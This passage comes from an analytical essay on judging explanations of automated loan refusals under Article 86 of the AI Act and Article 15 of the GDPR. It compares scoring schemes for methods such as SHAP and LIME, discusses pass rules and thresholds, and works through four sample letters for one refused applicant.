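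category score = Σ (λₛ × ratingₛ) / Σ λₛ

λₛ is 1 if property s is mandatory, 0.75 if it is preferable and 0.5 if it is partly required. The published totals imply that each rating is divided by 5. The total is the unweighted average of the three category scores. A method gets zero if it explains the wrong thing (for example, the whole system instead of one decision) or works at the wrong stage.

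The table shows five of the ten methods. Anchors, for example, scores 0.70 for faithfulness, 0.33 for robustness and 1 for complexity, which average 0.68. The totals for DiCE and LIME use the same formula. RuleSHAP is a surrogate made of if-then rules chosen with the help of SHAP.

| Method | No false positives | No false negatives | Stability | Resists manipulation | Sparsity | Total for Article 86 |
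|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |

SHAP ranked first for Article 86 of the AI Act and for the Act's other explanation duties. Sovrano and colleagues raised and lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the rankings did not change. They describe the scores as a guide to promising methods, not as proof of compliance.

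The ranking depends much more on the decision to average. Anchors comes second even though its stability rating of 1 means it lacks a mandatory property altogether. If an assessor instead required a minimum rating of 2 on each of the four mandatory properties, four of the ten methods would qualify. Only SHAP and RuleSHAP would meet a minimum of 3, and no method would meet a minimum of 4. Hwang and colleagues found that SHAP rankings were unstable on credit data. If that justified cutting SHAP's stability rating from 4 to 2, its average would fall only to 0.71 and it would still come first, but it would no longer meet a minimum of 3.

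Only part of this carries over to the GDPR. Article 86 of the AI Act requires "the main elements of the decision taken", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* quotes it, whereas a request under Article 15 of the GDPR also entitles the applicant to information about the procedure. A GDPR version of the scheme would therefore have to cover the system as well as the decision, and require at least reasonable completeness. Sovrano and colleagues coded Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act, which cover information for organisations that use high-risk systems, in roughly that way. SHAP again scored highest, at 0.84.

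Faithfulness corresponds fairly well to the criterion of actual application, and sparsity has some bearing on intelligibility. But none of the properties concerns whether the applicant's entries are correct, whether the output states how the factors combine, or whether anyone could use it to contest a decision. A method can therefore lead this ranking without addressing three of the six criteria.

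### Checking the kind of output first

Safety engineers have a similar problem with self-driving cars, because their standards require certain kinds of evidence without naming a method. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) derives 19 criteria from four safety publications and assesses whether the output of six kinds of explanation could satisfy each one in principle. One criterion requires a directed chain from a triggering condition to dangerous behaviour. SHAP fails it because its output is a ranked list, which contains no directed links, and calculating the ranks more carefully would not add them. Overall, SHAP satisfied four criteria, partly satisfied six and failed nine. A structural causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which, satisfied 16 and partly satisfied the other three.

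The same question saves an assessor a lot of work under the GDPR. A list of attributions cannot meet the procedure criterion because it does not show how the factors combine, and more background samples or faster software will not fix this omission.

Priyadershi and colleagues call their check "necessary but not sufficient" because the right kind of output can still have the wrong content. They altered 1,996 real driving clips in seven ways, such as adding fog or darkness, and fitted a causal model to the results. The model linked only three of the seven disturbances to a change in the car's path, although plain comparisons with the unaltered clips showed effects for all seven. An assessor can therefore reject a method for what it cannot express, but has to look at its output before accepting it.

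They also admit that they read "causal" in the standards strictly, and that another reading would have separated the methods less. The six criteria require a similar choice. An assessor who reads "procedure" as a list of factors and a cut-off will pass many more letters than one who also expects interactions.

Legal scholarship hasn't made these choices, so an assessor who wants a pass rule for the GDPR will probably have to write one. *Explainable AI and Law*, an earlier survey by lawyers and AI specialists, linked kinds of legal reasoning to forms of algorithmic decision-making. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derived requirements for explanation methods from several fields of European law. In 2026 Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber systematically reviewed work that tries to connect the two disciplines. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow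 Explanation* (2026), they found that it mostly fails to do so.

### Whether strength can offset weakness

The simplest rule is that an explanation must meet every criterion. The alternative is to average the scores, so that a very clear letter can pass despite a slight inaccuracy.

The law favours the first rule. Different provisions require plain language and an account of what the lender actually applied, and complying with one does not excuse a breach of the other. A court is unlikely to accept a false explanation because it was easy to read. The Court of Justice did let controllers leave out detail to keep the information concise, but that is a trade-off among explanations that are all good enough, such as when a lender drops a rounding step from its letter to save a paragraph.

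Requiring a letter to pass every check can lead the assessor to reject sound letters. Suppose each of the six checks wrongly fails a sound letter 5 per cent of the time, and that these errors are independent. A sound letter then passes all six with a probability of 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent, so the assessor would reject roughly one in four. To reduce these errors, the assessor should repeat a borderline check before failing a letter on it. The assessor should also judge everything the applicant has received together, because an attribution that fails on its own may do no harm in a letter that also states the rule.

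### Who sets the numbers

Several checks need no threshold. The entries in the letter either match the records or don't, and the lender can rerun the model to see whether a counterfactual is true. The assessor needs thresholds to decide how large an error in a surrogate is tolerable, which omissions are trivial, and how many test readers have to understand the letter.

Specialists have no agreed thresholds. *Position* (2026) analysed 617 papers on explainable AI with the help of a language model and found that 77 per cent proposed new methods, while only 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation should achieve. If a lender asks its data scientists for the accepted threshold, any number they give will be a guess.

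The controller has to demonstrate compliance, so it has to set the thresholds first. It should write them down before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to pick ones that its letters already meet. A supervisory authority or court can then reject its choice. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, could issue guidelines so that each lender doesn't have to set its own thresholds. *Institutionalizing Explainability*, a white paper on credit scoring, goes further and proposes treating explanations as a public good, with an intermediary institution between consumers and scoring companies. Somebody would have to create and fund this institution, but it would be better placed to set thresholds than any single lender because it would see letters from many lenders and have no refusals of its own to defend.

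A threshold is easier to defend if it is based on what the applicant would get wrong. The rule could be that an omitted step matters if leaving it out would mislead a careful reader about the score, the decision or what would have changed the decision. Under this rule, the extra 10-point deduction in the loan model matters and a rounding step doesn't, and nobody has to decide how many points are trivial.

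If the assessor has to use a numerical threshold without a firm basis for it, they should check whether a different threshold would change the verdict. Priyadershi and colleagues counted causal methods as necessary at a stage of development if they beat the others by at least 30 per cent of the available marks. They chose that figure themselves, but showed that any threshold up to 50 per cent would have picked out the same three stages. Reader tests seldom give such clear results. If 60 of 80 readers answer a question correctly, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 65 and 84 per cent, so a pass mark of 70 per cent would imply more precision than the result has.

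### Approving a method or judging each letter

Approving a lender's explanation method once is not enough, even if the lender refuses 10,000 people a year and would prefer a single approval. Suppose the lender's standard letter for the loan model is the additive card. The letter is right every time the assessor tries it on people with a clean payment record, but it is false for the applicant with one missed payment and two address changes. The right to an explanation belongs to each applicant, so a letter that is accurate for most people does not help this one.

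Judging every letter from scratch would be impractical, so the assessor can approve the description of the procedure and the general wording, including the tests with readers, once for each version of the model. Software can check the rest for each letter by comparing the entries with the records, replaying the decision and rerunning each counterfactual. A person should examine a random sample and any letter that the software flags. Each new version of the model needs a new approval, even if it makes nearly the same decisions.

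### Four answers to the refused applicant

The applicant has one missed payment and two address changes, scored 40 and needed 60. Suppose the lender is considering four possible answers to an Article 15 request:

- The additive card, with the applicant's entries filled in. It starts from 70 points, deducts 10 for the missed payment and 10 for the two address changes, and arrives at 50, below the cut-off of 60.
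- An attribution list. It starts from 70 points for someone with a clean record, attributes −15 to the one missed payment and −15 to the two address changes, and arrives at 40, below the cut-off of 60.
- The counterfactuals alone. With no missed payments, or with no address changes, the lender would have approved the loan. With one address change instead of two, it would still have refused.
- A short text that combines the rule, the interaction and the counterfactuals.

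The short text might read as follows:

> Our software refused your loan because your score was 40 and we lend at 60 or more. The score was based only on one missed payment (June) and two address changes (March and October), all reported by your credit bureau. Everyone starts with 70 points. We take off 10 for each missed payment and 5 for each address change. We take off another 10 from anyone who has both a missed payment and at least two address changes. That left you with 40. With no missed payments, or with no address changes, you would have scored 60 and got the loan. With one address change, you would have scored 55 and we would still have refused. We used this rule on 2 December 2026 and may change it. If an entry is wrong, or you want a person to review the decision, you can reply to this letter.

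In the table, a question mark means that another reasonable assessor could decide the other way.

| Criterion | Additive card | Attribution list | Counterfactuals alone | Short text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Pass | Pass | Fail? | Pass |
| Procedure | Fail? | Fail | Fail? | Pass |
| Actual application | Fail | Pass? | Pass | Pass |
| Result | Fail? | Pass? | Pass? | Pass |
| Intelligibility | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass? |
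| Contestability | Pass? | Fail? | Pass | Pass? |
| Verdict if every criterion must be met | Fail | Fail | Fail? | Pass? |

The card gets two question marks because the application would have been refused even without the deduction it omits. An assessor who cares only about the outcome could therefore accept its account of the procedure and the result. Anyone who replays the decision would have to fail the card on actual application, because it gives a score of 50 and the model gave 40. On contestability, the card directs the applicant to both entries but omits the deduction they might most want to dispute.

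The attribution list is correctly calculated, and its numbers add up to the real score. But the lender never deducted 15 points for anything, so an assessor could reasonably fail the list on actual application. It certainly fails on procedure. It also fails on intelligibility, because it misleads careful readers about the effect of a clean payment record. That misunderstanding could discourage the applicant from correcting a wrong payment entry.

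Assessors could disagree most about the counterfactuals. All three are true and easy to follow. They omit the number of payments the applicant missed and the fact that the lender used no other data, but this is a gap only if the list of data must be complete. They also don't explain how the lender calculates scores, though a court that read paragraph 62 of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* generously might accept that. Two honest assessors could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the whole answer.

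Some readers may misunderstand the sentence with two conditions in the short text, and the text doesn't say why moving house should count. A reader test can settle the first doubt. The second depends on whether the assessor expects the lender to explain why it uses a factor. Doing so is good practice, but the duty doesn't clearly require it.

If an explanation must meet every criterion to pass, the card and the list fail however the doubtful entries are resolved, because each has at least one undisputed failure. The short text's pass is less certain, because it would fail if either of its doubtful entries were decided against the lender.

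Averaging would produce quite different results. As the entries stand, the card and the list each meet three of the six criteria, the counterfactuals meet four, and the short text meets all six. If a lenient assessor resolved every doubt in the lender's favour, the card would meet five of the six, or 83 per cent. It would then clear a pass mark of 80 per cent, and the applicant would receive a letter with the wrong score.

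### A wrong pass and a wrong failure

Even the short text can pass when it should fail. Suppose the lender sends a letter with the same wording to the applicant in the earlier example who has never moved. The letter says her credit bureau reported one missed payment and two address changes, but the software entered the address changes by default when the bureau did not respond. The assessor still finds both figures in the lender's records, replays the decision and gets 40. All the counterfactuals are true of the model, and test readers understand the letter.

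The letter passes every check but is still false about where the data came from. It also sends her to the bureau, which has no such entry to correct. The assessor compared the letter with the stored inputs but should also have traced those inputs to their source. Adding that step to the data check would have revealed the failed query, if the lender had logged it.

An accurate explanation can wrongly fail if the assessor tests for a property that the law does not require. For example, an assessor might adopt stability from the scoring schemes and decide that one more address change may alter the total deduction in an explanation by at most 10 points. An accurate letter gives a deduction of 15 points for someone with one missed payment and one address change, and 30 for the applicant, who has moved twice. The difference is 15 points, so the letter fails. The additive card gives deductions of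 15 and 20, so it passes.

The accurate letter changes abruptly because the lender's rule does. The assessor would have been right to worry if the explanation had changed abruptly while the model treated the two people the same way, as happens when SHAP draws a new background sample. A stability check should therefore compare changes in the explanation with changes in the model's output. Otherwise, the check gives the lender a reason to replace an accurate letter with a false one that changes more smoothly.
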